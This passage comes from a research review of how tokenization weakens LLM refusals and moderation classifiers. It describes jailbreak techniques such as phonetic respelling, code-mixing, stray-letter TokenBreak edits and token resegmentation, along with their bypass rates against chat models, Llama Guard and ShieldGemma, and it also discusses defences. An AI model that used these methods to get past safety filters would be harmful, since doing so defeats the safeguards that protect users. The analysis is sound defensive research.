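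The high rate of flips also depends on alterations that an optimisation procedure picked for this purpose. A random typo would do far less.

### Where in the model the signal goes missing

Li and colleagues used activation patching to find out where the signal fails. In this method, researchers run a model on an original request that it refuses and save its internal vectors. Then they run it on an altered version that it would otherwise not refuse, and at one layer they overwrite its vectors with the saved ones. If the refusal comes back, the difference between the two runs at that layer was enough to decide the outcome. Repeating this for every layer shows where the refusal can be restored.

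In these experiments, the disrupted signal lay in roughly the last 30% of layers, or about the last ten in a 32-layer model. Models combine tokens into words much earlier, mostly within the first six layers in Llama 2. So the model has usually assembled the words before the refusal signal is disrupted, which fits the idea that it can understand a request without refusing it.

But locating the failure in late layers is weaker evidence about tokenization than it looks. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examined a model that had lost its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data, with no unusual tokens involved. Copying in the final layer's activations from the safe version restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing. This isn't very surprising, because copying the activations that produce the output comes close to copying the answer.

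Refusal also seems to form late when the model works normally. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended to a prompt either a word associated with harm, such as "illegal", or a neutral word of the same length, such as "compass", and compared the internal vectors of Qwen3.5-4B. At the added word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word, and it barely predicted whether the model would refuse. At the end of the prompt, just before the reply, different harm words had shifted the model's state in a largely shared direction, and that shift did predict refusal. Feed-forward networks in late layers produced 73% of the shift.

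If refusal normally forms in late layers, any successful attack will appear as a missing signal there. Patching finds where restoring that signal is sufficient to bring back refusal, but the fault may have begun earlier. An early layer might represent a harmful word only faintly, with no noticeable effect until the later layers that compute refusal, where the signal is too weak to trigger it.

A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *HARC* (2026) finds that harmfulness and refusal correspond to separate directions in a model's internal vectors, and that in Llama-3.1-8B the two diverge most in the late layers. When two directions are nearly at right angles, an input can move the model along one and hardly at all along the other. *HARC* hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit this separation by suppressing the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is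 present, which would explain how a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer.

### How much refusal depends on single words

Li and colleagues also altered selected words and traced the disruption to the safety words, those that mark a request as harmful. This is the best evidence that refusal depends on particular tokens. If strange-looking text weakened refusal in general, breaking up neutral words should have weakened it about as much.

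Experiments with ordinary spelling and tokens support a weaker version of the claim. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. When they added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of requests the models had previously answered, refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. When they took harmless requests the models had wrongly refused and replaced one word with a synonym without harmful associations, refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed the rates by at most 2 points.

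Replacing the word that named the harm with a milder synonym lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points on harmful requests that the models had refused. The wording therefore matters, but the models still refused most of the requests, so they must also have relied on the rest of the request or on its meaning. The test left out some of the most blatant requests, because for about a quarter of them the word naming the harm has no synonym without harmful associations.

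*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reached a similar view by testing harmful and harmless requests, each with and without alarming words. Whether the small open models tested refused a request depended much more on its harm than on its vocabulary. Alarming words had a smaller effect, which was to make the models refuse harmless requests. The models' internal representation of harm didn't depend on these words.

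Safety training also seems to attach refusal to whole phrases, not only to obviously harmful words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed only the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and called the innocent phrasing that remained "refusal triggers". In the model's internal vectors, harmless requests that it rejected were closer to these triggers than harmless requests that it accepted. Splitting a single word leaves the surrounding phrasing intact, while randomly splitting the entire request breaks up that phrasing too.

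Fragmenting a safety word seems to weaken safety measures more than replacing it with a synonym. In Li and colleagues' study, about four in ten refused requests ended in a harmful reply, whereas Zhang and colleagues' substitutions raised the harmfulness of replies by at most 0.04. The comparison is loose, because one team searched for effective alterations while the other made a single polite substitution, and they used different judges. A plausible reason for the difference is that both changes remove a familiar cue, but fragmentation may also blur the meaning, which a synonym leaves easy to read.

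### What happens inside a model when words are respelled

The most detailed study of model internals is *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, by Darpan Aswal and Siddharth Jaiswal. They argue that respelling a sensitive word by its sound makes the tokenizer split it into harmless-looking pieces that the model can still understand but that no longer trigger a refusal.

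They prepared 460 harmful questions in three steps. They recast each as a hypothetical scenario in English, then replaced some of the English with Hindi written in Latin letters, and finally respelled key words. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini judged the reply a successful attack after each step, without an added jailbreak.

| Model | English scenario | Hindi mixed in | Key words respelled |
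|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 24% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% |

Mixing in Hindi raised the success rate in all four models. Respelling then raised it by a further 26 points in GPT-4o mini and 29 in Llama, but lowered it in Gemma and Mistral. The share of non-refusals that addressed the original question also fell in those two models, from 89% to 65% in Gemma and from 94% to 74% in Mistral, while it stayed at 99% in GPT-4o mini and at 95% or above in Llama. Respelling seems to help an attacker only if the model can still understand the question.

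**Attribution scores.** Aswal and Jaiswal then used integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B to estimate how much each input token contributed to a refusal. This method moves the input step by step from a blank baseline to the real prompt and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. In English, the safety-related words scored high from the input layer through layer 8, and two of the three stayed high through layer 16. The scores were much the same in the version with Hindi mixed in, where those words stayed in English. After respelling, the fragments of those words scored low.

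This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers analysed a small set of prompts, chosen because respelling made the attack succeed where mixing in Hindi mostly hadn't. Also, at least in the method's basic form, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the prompt and the baseline. When a model is less inclined to refuse, there is less refusal to divide among the tokens, so low scores partly reflect the failure they are supposed to explain.

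A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. At each layer, the researchers trained one to distinguish harmful English prompts from safe ones, then applied it unchanged to the respelled versions. On English text, the probes were about 99% accurate at every layer. On respelled text, their accuracy started near 50% (chance), reached about 99% between layers 7 and 17, and fell back to about 50% from layer 24 onwards.

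The researchers place the boundary at layer 17 of 32. The complete collapse at layer 24 is also close to the start of the last 30% of layers, which roughly agrees with the patching results from Li and colleagues. However, a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is gone, because the later layers may still mark the respelled request as harmful in a direction that a probe trained on English can't detect. The safe prompts also came from a general collection of everyday requests, so the probes may have learned to recognise topics as much as harm.

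**Enforcing equal outputs.** The researchers' intervention deals with part of this problem. They froze everything up to layer 17 and trained only the later layers, with a penalty of the form

loss = (1 − similarity of internal vectors) + difference between output probabilities

Both terms compare the respelled prompt with its English version, using the original model's behaviour in English as the fixed target. After training, the probes were 90% to 99% accurate in the later layers. On 521 respelled prompts that a fine-tuned model had generated, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 22%.

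Because the early layers stayed frozen, the information that the later layers used to restore refusal must already have been present by layer 17 in the original model, which didn't use it to refuse. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and I know of none stronger elsewhere.

The researchers used no refusal labels, but the English outputs that the model had to imitate were often refusals, so in practice they trained it to refuse respelled requests. The attack success rate could also have fallen because the model refuses more requests of all kinds. The researchers report that 91% of non-refusal answers were relevant, but this figure wouldn't reveal an increase in refusals.

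### Does respelling isolate tokenization?

Aswal and Jaiswal call the tokenizer the root of the vulnerability, but their design doesn't quite support that. The hypothetical framing can't explain the differences between the three versions because it is the same in all of them, but the Hindi is harder to rule out. In the paper's worked example, the final version replaces one of the three safety-related words with a Hindi translation instead of respelling it, so that word's low score may have as much to do with language as with fragments.

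Language mixing alone may cause harm-related words to lose attribution. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, found this loss in mixed-language sentences and argue that corrupted spelling is not the only cause. Aswal and Jaiswal saw little such loss in their mixed-language prompts, but they had selected prompts on which mixing alone rarely worked.

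Even in plain English, respelling a word changes its characters as well as its tokens. The respelled word is rarer, looks informal and may resemble other words. Resegmentation avoids these problems because it leaves the text identical. Repeating the probes and the frozen-layer training on resegmented English would test the tokenizer's role much more cleanly, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

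### Why helpful answers survive the same splits

A more basic problem with the standard argument is that the examples that teach a model to be helpful also contain only canonical tokens, yet fine-tuning on them is what enables models to answer unusually split requests fluently. If helpfulness carries over to unseen splits, their absence from the training data can't by itself explain why refusal doesn't.

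The small size of post-training can't explain why refusal fails on unusual splits either. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a single set of instruction-following examples, far less training than a commercial model gets, and it replied fluently to unusual splits. Geh and colleagues suggested size as a possible explanation but didn't test it. Li and colleagues tried adding the missing examples, but the extra training often failed or made models refuse harmless requests too, which also counts against a simple shortage of data.

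Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measure the two behaviours. The benchmark scores for helpful answers are averages over random splits, while most of the refusal scores come from splits or alterations chosen to defeat refusal. When Steger and colleagues chose splits to spoil ordinary answers, those answers got worse too. Only Geh and colleagues' small experiment with random tokenizations of one harmful request tests refusal in the same way as helpfulness.

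There is probably also a real difference between answering and refusing. A chat model answers by default, and it can do so with only a rough idea of what the user wants. Refusal is an exception for certain requests, which the model must first recognise. If it doesn't recognise one, it answers as usual.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal evidence of harm exceeds 1.0, and a certain request normally produces 1.2. If an unusual split weakens all the information the model gets from the text by 20%, the evidence drops to 0.96 and the model answers. That answer may be only slightly worse than usual. A more blatant request that normally produces 3.0 would still produce 2.4, and the model would refuse it.

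On this account, refusal can be as robust as comprehension and still fail more visibly, because a small loss is enough to take the model below the threshold for refusing. The thin margins that Li and Liu measured fit this account well. If it is correct, requests that a model only narrowly refuses in canonical form should be the first to get through when the split changes, which researchers could test.

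Narrow training may also carry over to unusual tokenizations less well than broad training. Fine-tuning for helpfulness covers almost every subject, whereas refusal examples cover a limited range of harms in fairly standard wording. A similar weakness appears outside safety training. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that facts developers had edited or removed from a model often resurfaced under non-canonical tokenizations.

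### Rival explanations

**General unfamiliarity.** Unusual tokens may weaken refusal simply because the input, like many other odd inputs, is unlike anything in the safety data. If so, the tokens of harmful words have no special role. The targeted alterations in Li and colleagues' study are evidence against this explanation, at least for boundary manipulation. It remains possible for resegmentation, because the random splits in Geh and colleagues' experiment broke up harmful and neutral words alike.

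**Partial loss of comprehension.** The model may comply because it hasn't fully understood the request. This probably explains some of the flips that led to no harmful reply, and it fits the drop in relevance in Gemma and Mistral. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, which gave harmful answers to half or more of the respelled prompts and almost always stayed on the subject. A misunderstood question doesn't usually get a correct answer. But a model could fail to recognize that a request is harmful and still understand enough to answer it, so this account overlaps a good deal with the threshold account.

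Models may refuse because they have learned to react to certain words and phrases, with little regard to what the request means. Results from Zhang and colleagues show that such cues matter, but Kwon's results suggest that the harm itself matters more. Cues alone also would not easily explain why models still refuse most requests after the key word is changed.

The evidence best fits a combined explanation, in which refusal depends on both meaning and familiar wording, and unusual tokens weaken both. In this account, the margin in favor of refusal is often small enough for the combined loss to make the model answer. How much each part contributes is unknown and may differ between resegmentation and boundary manipulation.

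An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping a harmful request's text the same and splitting either its safety words or an equal number of neutral words into the same number of pieces. If both versions weakened refusal equally, general unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. If only splitting the safety words weakened refusal, researchers could ask the model to define or repeat those words to see whether it had lost their meaning or had understood them and answered anyway.

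## Moderation classifiers and the tokenizers they depend on

An attacker can get past a moderation classifier with any text that the classifier misclassifies but the chat model behind it still interprets correctly. Spam and insults are instead aimed at people, who don't read in tokens.

Classifiers tend to be small models, and small models seem to handle misspelled words badly. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) tested nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector and often share their basic design with classifiers. With 10% of characters replaced at random, the models kept only 51% to 63% of their score at judging how similar two sentences are. If the average word has five letters, this alters about 41% of words (1 − 0.9⁵). According to the paper's fitted curve for word deletion, deleting 41% of words would leave about 54% of the score. For these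 models, then, misspelling a word does about as much harm as deleting it, although a person would still recognise most of the misspelled words. Larger language models declined less under the same noise, but they were measured differently, so the comparison is loose.

### Hate-speech detectors and spaces

This gap predates chat models. The 2018 study *All You Need is "Love"* altered only the spaces in hateful messages and tested seven hate-speech classifiers on the result. Two used short character sequences as input, and five used whole words. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of hateful messages caught with the share of flagged messages that were hateful.

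| Classifiers | Original text | Spaces added inside words | All spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based (2) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Word-based (5) | 0.43–0.76 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.00–0.01 |

A word-based classifier has a fixed list of words and replaces anything else with a single "unknown" mark. A person can read a message without spaces with a little effort, but to the classifier it is one long word that isn't on the list. The classifier therefore receives only one unknown mark and can't tell the message from any other message without spaces.

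Training on altered examples brought the word-based classifiers back to within 0.10 of their original scores when spaces had been added. It barely helped when spaces had been removed, because each message then becomes a new "word" that is unlikely to appear again. Removing the spaces from all text, in training and in use, protected the character-based classifiers from both manipulations and lowered their scores by at most 0.03.

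The same study tested Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity scorer, on nine rude sentences, which originally scored between 0.88 and 0.99. Removing the spaces and adding one friendly word lowered every score to 0.37 or less. The added word makes it hard to say how much of the drop came from spacing.

Subword tokenizers rarely produce an unknown token because they can split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. But they still break altered words into fragments, and character-based models handle those words better. Tao and colleagues gave the same further training to four models, three that use subwords and one, CANINE, that reads single characters. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%.

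### What a stray letter does

Suppose someone types "hidea" instead of "idea". A WordPiece tokenizer takes the longest match first, so if its vocabulary contains "hide", it outputs hide / ##a. The classifier then receives no token for "idea".

A Unigram tokenizer compares whole splits instead. Take made-up probabilities of 0.01 for "h", 0.002 for "idea", 0.001 for "hide" and 0.01 for "a":

h / idea: 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002

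hide / a: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The split that keeps "idea" whole has a probability of 2 in 100,000, against 1 in 100,000 for hide / a, so the tokenizer chooses the first. The margin depends entirely on how common the words are. If "hide" had a probability of 0.003, hide / a would be more probable by 3 to 2, and Unigram would break up "idea" as well.

With BPE, the order of the merge rules determines how a string such as "hidea" is split. If the rule that joins h and i comes early, the i can no longer be part of an "idea" token. If the rules that build "idea" come first, the word stays whole, with a separate h in front of it. Schulz and colleagues describe BPE as splitting words from left to right, which is only loosely true. Rule order may partly explain why BPE did better than WordPiece in their tests.

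Even when Unigram keeps the word intact, the classifier's input changes slightly, because `idea` inside a longer word usually has a different token ID from `_idea` after a space. The classifier needs to have learned that the two tokens mean much the same thing. In Schulz and colleagues' example, the Unigram tokenizer made this change, and its classifier still labelled the sentence correctly.

### The TokenBreak results

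*TokenBreak* measured what such letters do to real classifiers. Schulz and colleagues picked nine public classifiers from Hugging Face, one for each combination of three tasks and three tokenization algorithms, and ran 1,000 samples through each. They then added single letters to the front of some words in the samples that the classifier caught. The table's fourth column shows how often this manipulation succeeded, and the last column also counts the samples that the classifier missed before any letters were added.

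| Task | Tokenizer | Caught in original form | Of those, missed after the change | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62.2% | 2.09% | 39.1% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 58.8% | 11.90% | 48.2% |
| Prompt injection | Unigram | 35.6% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Spam | BPE | 98.1% | 4.28% | 6.1% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 99.2% | 78.93% | 79.1% |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
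| Toxicity | BPE | 78.4% | 25.26% | 41.4% |
| Toxicity | WordPiece | 78.5% | 76.05% | 81.2% |
| Toxicity | Unigram | 87.7% | 0% | 12.3% |

The WordPiece spam filter went from missing fewer than 1 in 100 spam messages to missing about 79 in 100, which makes it nearly useless against anyone who knows the trick. Unigram's zero failures in all three tests are unlikely to be luck. Even for prompt injection, where the classifier had caught only 356 samples to begin with, zero failures suggest a true failure rate below about 1% for this kind of change.

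For prompt injection, though, the classifier whose output never changed also missed the most attacks, so a developer who chose it for its tokenizer alone would get a stable filter that misses many of them.

Results for WordPiece alone range from 11.90% to 78.93%, and the BPE toxicity classifier did worse than the WordPiece prompt-injection classifier. The task, the training data or the individual model must therefore matter as well as the tokenization algorithm.

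### How much of this is the tokenizer?

Schulz and colleagues conclude that a developer can tell from a classifier's model family whether it is vulnerable. The nine tests alone don't establish this, because each cell of the table holds a single classifier and the tokenization algorithm varies with the model family. All three BPE classifiers are RoBERTa models, the WordPiece ones are BERT or its smaller relative DistilBERT, and the Unigram ones are DeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa. These families differ in training text and architecture as well as in how they split words.

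Better evidence comes from the same paper's defence, tokenizer translation, which changes the tokens but not the classifier. A Unigram tokenizer first splits the text. Software then looks up each piece in the classifier's vocabulary, and the classifier's tokenizer splits any piece that isn't there. "Hidea" becomes "h" and "idea". Both pieces are probably in a WordPiece classifier's vocabulary, in which case the classifier receives "idea" intact.

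| Task | BPE, before | BPE, after | WordPiece, before | WordPiece, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.09% | 0.00% | 11.90% | 0.17% |
| Spam | 4.28% | 4.08% | 78.93% | 29.74% |
| Toxicity | 25.26% | 18.88% | 76.05% | 22.93% |

The mean attack success rate across the six classifiers fell from 33.09% to 12.63%. Nearly all of this drop came from the WordPiece classifiers, whose mean fell from 55.6% to 17.6%, while the mean for the BPE classifiers fell from 10.5% to 7.7%. Since only the tokens changed, the way the text is split must cause much of the weakness in the WordPiece classifiers.

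Tao and colleagues found something similar using a different method. Their nine embedding models' reactions to replaced characters had a spread of 14.2% around the average. Among models that shared a tokenizer, the spread was only 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another.

Translation is an attractive defence because it needs no retraining, but the WordPiece spam filter still misses almost 30% of the altered messages it would otherwise catch. Translation is also itself a form of resegmentation, since the classifier's own tokenizer would never output h / idea for "hidea". It will therefore give the classifier unfamiliar sequences for some ordinary but rare words too. Schulz and colleagues do not report detection or false-alarm rates on unaltered text after translation, and a developer would want both before deploying it.

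Adding a letter to the front of a word disrupts longest-match splitting the most. If the letter is added at the end instead, WordPiece may well produce `idea / ##h`, which keeps the word intact. Replacing a letter in the middle breaks the word for every tokenizer, including Unigram.

The ranking may even reverse for replaced letters. Tao and colleagues found that, at a 10% noise rate, replacing one letter changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The ratio of the first number to the second was largest for tokenizers from SentencePiece, a program whose default algorithm is Unigram, and smallest for byte-level BPE tokenizers.

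Altıntaş and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison, with 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers. Under typos and similar noise in English, the model with XGLM's Unigram tokenizer lost 12% of its accuracy, the one with a WordPiece tokenizer lost 18%, and the BPE models lost between 11% and 19%. These models answered multiple-choice questions and weren't trained as classifiers, but the spread among the BPE models suggests that the tokenization algorithm alone doesn't determine how well a model handles noise.

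Schulz and colleagues mention an attack on models with Unigram tokenizers, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small prompt-injection classifier. They add that the attack is of limited use because it often produces text that the chat model can't fully interpret. Meta's model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists tokenization that resists manipulated spaces and fragmented tokens among the improvements over the first version, so at least one large developer treats susceptibility to these manipulations as a real weakness. The safest reading of the three zeros is only that Unigram resists added first letters.

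People can almost certainly still understand altered spam and toxic messages, because they read past a stray letter. For prompt injection, Schulz and colleagues compared the original and altered versions of two prompts on one small chat model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model responded much the same way to both versions, as the researchers wanted to show. It declined to give a password, and when asked for the text of the previous prompt in French, it translated the request itself. But neither injection worked in either form, so the test doesn't demonstrate a complete attack. Judging by the results on unusual splits, larger chat models probably read such text more easily.

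### Guard models and resegmented text

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are moderation classifiers built from chat-sized language models. Llama Guard uses the same tokenizer as Llama 3, and ShieldGemma uses the same tokenizer as Gemma 2. Geh and colleagues could therefore test the classifiers on the tokenizations they had chosen to attack the two chat models, without changing them. They counted a request as missed if the classifier gave it a 50% or lower probability of being unsafe.

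| Guard | Requests | Bypass rate, canonical | Bypass rate, resegmented | Net increase in missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AdvBench (520) | 3.27% | 16.15% | 67 |
| Llama Guard | Malicious (100) | 9.00% | 16.00% | 7 |
| Llama Guard | Masterkey (45) | 33.33% | 55.56% | 10 |
| ShieldGemma | AdvBench (520) | 53.27% | 63.27% | 52 |
| ShieldGemma | Malicious (100) | 79.00% | 86.00% | 7 |
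| ShieldGemma | Masterkey (45) | 80.00% | 86.67% | 3 |

All six rates rose, but three of the increases amount to seven requests or fewer and could easily be noise. The AdvBench results are more reliable. Llama Guard's bypass rate on AdvBench grew about fivefold, from a low base.

ShieldGemma's main problem is that it missed more than half of the AdvBench requests even in their ordinary form, which Geh and colleagues attribute to a general tendency to label questions safe. Its smaller relative increase in misses is misleading because it had caught only 243 requests to begin with. At least 52 of those (21%) got through after resegmentation, compared with at least 67 of 503 (13%) for Llama Guard. By *TokenBreak*'s measure of success, ShieldGemma was therefore the more fragile of the two.

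Nobody had tuned these tokenizations against the guards. Geh and colleagues argue that this is the realistic test, because an attacker wants an answer from the chat model and gains nothing by fooling the guard alone. An attacker who searched for a tokenization that worked on both the chat model and the guard would presumably do better. Like the chat-model tests, this test lacks a comparison with random splits.

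Jailbreaks that add text often made harmful requests easier for Llama Guard to detect, probably because the added text itself looks suspicious. On Masterkey, Llama Guard missed a third of the plain requests but none of those inside FFA's fixed template or with a GCG suffix. Unlike these jailbreaks, resegmentation adds no text. Llama Guard's worst AdvBench result was 24.81%, when resegmentation was combined with AutoDAN, compared with 11.35% for AutoDAN alone.

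A harmful answer reaches the user only if the guard and the chat model both fail on the same request. The paper does not report how often this happens. If the two failures were independent, 16% of AdvBench requests would get past Llama Guard and about 24% of Llama 3's replies to those would get the top harm rating, or roughly 4% of all requests. The true figure would be higher if the failures tend to occur together, which they may, because a split that hides the harm from one model could also hide it from another that uses the same tokens.

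This assumes that the guard receives the attacker's token numbers. If the server sends it text instead, the guard tokenizes the request normally and classifies it as accurately as usual, even when the chat model receives the unusual split. Re-encoding the request protects both models. Boundary manipulation has no such simple remedy. It also affects language models that judge other models' replies, which can mislabel harmful text when inserted characters change how its words split.

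### Cleaning up the text

A developer can try to undo an alteration by normalising the text before the tokenizer runs. Normalisation converts variant characters to a standard form and removes invisible ones, and some versions also repair spacing or spelling. Much of the recent evidence comes from detectors of AI-written text, which face the same tricks as moderation classifiers.

Invisible characters are easy to remove. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), inserting them left documents with almost no three-character sequences in common with the originals, but cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly. The researchers conclude that high published success rates for such attacks mostly reflect whether anyone cleaned the text and have little to do with the detector's quality.

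Look-alike letters are harder to remove because the software needs a list of which letters to replace. The full list from the Unicode standard removed 98.0% of the substituted letters but didn't restore detection. The researchers' shorter list removed 61.8%. The full list also rewrote 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for the shorter one. It increased false accusations against human writers in four of the nine detectors, while the shorter list increased them in none.

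In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, normalisation limited the XGLM-style model's loss of accuracy on styled characters to 11%, compared with an average of 53% across all 14 models. But normalisation inevitably discards some information, so the tokenizer can't represent the difference between x² and x2. A chat model needs that distinction to do mathematics and a toxicity filter doesn't, which is a good reason to give the normalised text only to the classifier and the original to the chat model.

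*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier and reports a test of text-cleaning software on 520 prompts with six kinds of alteration. The alterations lowered the classifier's average F1 score from 0.496 to 0.405, and cleaning recovered 0.069 of the loss. Cleaning also reduced the share of labels changed by an alteration from 8.7% to 3.0%, and to zero for look-alike letters. The researchers call the test a partly closed loop because the software undoes the kinds of alteration they knew how to generate. An attacker who studied the software would look for an alteration it doesn't cover.

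The timing of the cleaning also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) found that cleaning a detector's training data removed altered examples it would have learned from, so its developers now train on raw text and clean only the text that the detector classifies.

None of these steps repairs "hidea", because its five letters are all ordinary. Repairing it takes spelling correction, which is ambiguous in the same way as the tokenization, since deleting one letter can give either "idea" or "hide". In the 2018 study, swapping letters inside words cut the F1 scores of the five word-based classifiers to between 0.23 and 0.40. A spell-checker raised them to between 0.36 and 0.68, nearly the original level for two of the five.

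*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on a newer corrector that sees only the altered text. It flags words that are rare or unusually fragmented and replaces each with the most common known word within two edits. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81, while using fragmentation alone gave 0.70 to 0.75. The corrector restored 67% of the altered words. The researchers also tried rewriting every flagged word, but rejected this because 22% to 25% would have been false repairs. Such a rule can wrongly change names. For example, "Emilee" is two edits from "Emily", so a corrector that didn't know the rarer name might well replace it.

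### Counting characters per token

A filter can also leave the text unchanged and check whether it splits into unusually short tokens. Tokenizers represent common words with long tokens but break encoded or scrambled text into short ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) flags a prompt if its average number of characters per token falls below a threshold. The check adds almost no computation, since the chat model's tokenizer has to process the text anyway.

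In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from a famous speech into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token, and for the other three tested it was between 2.69 and 2.81.

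The test set had about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five encodings: the letter-shifting cipher, reversed text, binary, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) and digits in place of letters. Accuracy was 99.7% to 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer. The filter did better than one based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The perplexity filter didn't clearly separate the original prompts from the encoded ones, and it requires running a language model.

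Those results are for text encoded from beginning to end. A few added letters barely change the average. If each added letter splits a word into one more token, the speech would need about 125 added letters to fall below the threshold, or nearly one for every token in the passage. The filter as tested would therefore miss the kind of change that *TokenBreak* relies on. It would do better against heavy resegmentation if it counts the tokens the server received, because a randomly chosen split averages around two characters per token. However, re-encoding already deals with that case.

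For prompts that mix ordinary and encoded text, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest a sliding window that checks a few tokens at a time. They show a five-token window finding a stretch of Base64. A window short enough to detect one broken word would also flag harmless runs of short words, such as "I am at a", which has nine characters in four tokens, or 2.25 characters per token.

Even with this high accuracy, the filter could raise many false alarms in practice. For each tokenizer, the reported accuracy is identical for four of the five encodings (99.6% with Qwen 3, for example), as would be expected if the filter caught every prompt in those encodings and made all its mistakes on the same ordinary prompts. Each comparison has equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts, so an overall error rate of 0.4% would then mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary ones. The same reasoning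 gives about 0.4% for Llama 3.2's tokenizer and 1.2% for Gemma 3's. If one prompt in 1,000 on a service were encoded, a filter with a 0.8% false-alarm rate would flag about eight ordinary prompts for every encoded one.

Those estimates are for English prompts, and other material would fare worse. Qwen 3's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, according to Altıntaş and colleagues, so a column of numbers averages close to one character per token and falls far below the threshold. Code full of brackets and short variable names could also fall below it, as could a list of uncommon names.

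Chinese and Arabic are harder still, because ordinary text in these scripts has few characters per token, which makes it hard for the filter to distinguish from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan propose running a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, to recognise such text. GPT-2 usually needs more than one token for a Chinese character, and each token decodes separately to at least one symbol. The lengths of the decoded tokens therefore add up to more than the length of the text. If three Chinese characters take six tokens, the total is at least six, twice the length of the text. For plain English, the total equals the length.

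This shows which prompts the filter shouldn't compare with the English threshold, but it doesn't provide a threshold for them. The researchers leave encoded Chinese and Arabic aside because of a lack of evidence that such attacks succeed. A service that exempted these scripts would avoid false alarms for people who write in them, but it would leave their prompts unfiltered.

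## Training models to treat all segmentations alike

Re-encoding and text cleaning change the input before it reaches the model. Developers could instead train the model so that the split makes no difference. The ideal is a model that, for every tokenization v of a text x, gives each reply y the same probability as it does for the canonical tokenization v\*:

P(y | v) = P(y | v\*) for every v in T(x)

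A model that refused every request would satisfy this condition, so developers also have to check that their model still answers harmless ones.

No real model meets the condition exactly, so researchers measure how close a model comes. Average robustness is how well it does on randomly drawn tokenizations, and worst-case robustness is how well it does on the most damaging one. Suppose a harmful request has 1,000 tokenizations and the model refuses 990 of them. Its average robustness is 99%, but its worst-case robustness is zero because an attacker needs only one of the other ten. Even an attacker who drew tokenizations at random would have about a 63% chance of finding one within 100 tries.

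Real requests have far too many tokenizations to test every one, so researchers use a search to estimate the worst case. It is always possible that a better search would find a worse tokenization.

### Random splits in machine translation

Training on varied splits is older than chat models. Kudo designed the Unigram tokenizer partly for this purpose, to make translation models more robust. In his method, subword regularization, the software draws a new cut each time a sentence comes up in training. The chance of drawing a cut is proportional to

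P(cut)^α

where a smaller α makes the choice more even. In the earlier "hugs" example, hug / s was 200 times as probable as h / ug / s. With α = 1, the software would draw it 200 times as often. With α = 0.1, one of the values Kudo used, it would draw it only 1.7 times as often.

BPE has no such probabilities, so Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, skipped merges at random. Under the toy merge rules, "lower" normally becomes low / er·, but skipping the merge of lo and w leaves lo / w / er·. They usually skipped 10% of merges during training and none afterwards. This raised translation quality by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with human translations. At high skipping rates, the models couldn't translate at all, because they had trained on text split almost into characters and were then given ordinary tokens.

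*MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) adapted the idea to WordPiece by ignoring random vocabulary entries during the search for the longest match, and this improved BERT's performance. Stray letters fooled WordPiece classifiers more often than other classifiers, but the method would help with this only indirectly. The tokens hide / ##a spell "hidea", and no random split of "idea" produces them. The classifier might learn more about how words are spelled, but its training wouldn't include the altered input. All stochastic tokenization has this limitation, since it covers resegmentation directly and boundary manipulation only by extension.

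### Splitting prompts at random as they arrive

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used BPE-dropout at run time, instead of in training, to disrupt adversarial suffixes. Attackers tune these suffixes to exact tokens, so breaking up the tokens might disable the suffix and leave the request readable. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded with normal tokens and with 40% of merges skipped.

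| Model | Plain request, normal | Plain request, random split | With suffix, normal | With suffix, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 6% | 11% | 79% | 52% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 33% | 95% | 52% |
| Falcon | 78% | 73% | 70% | 78% |

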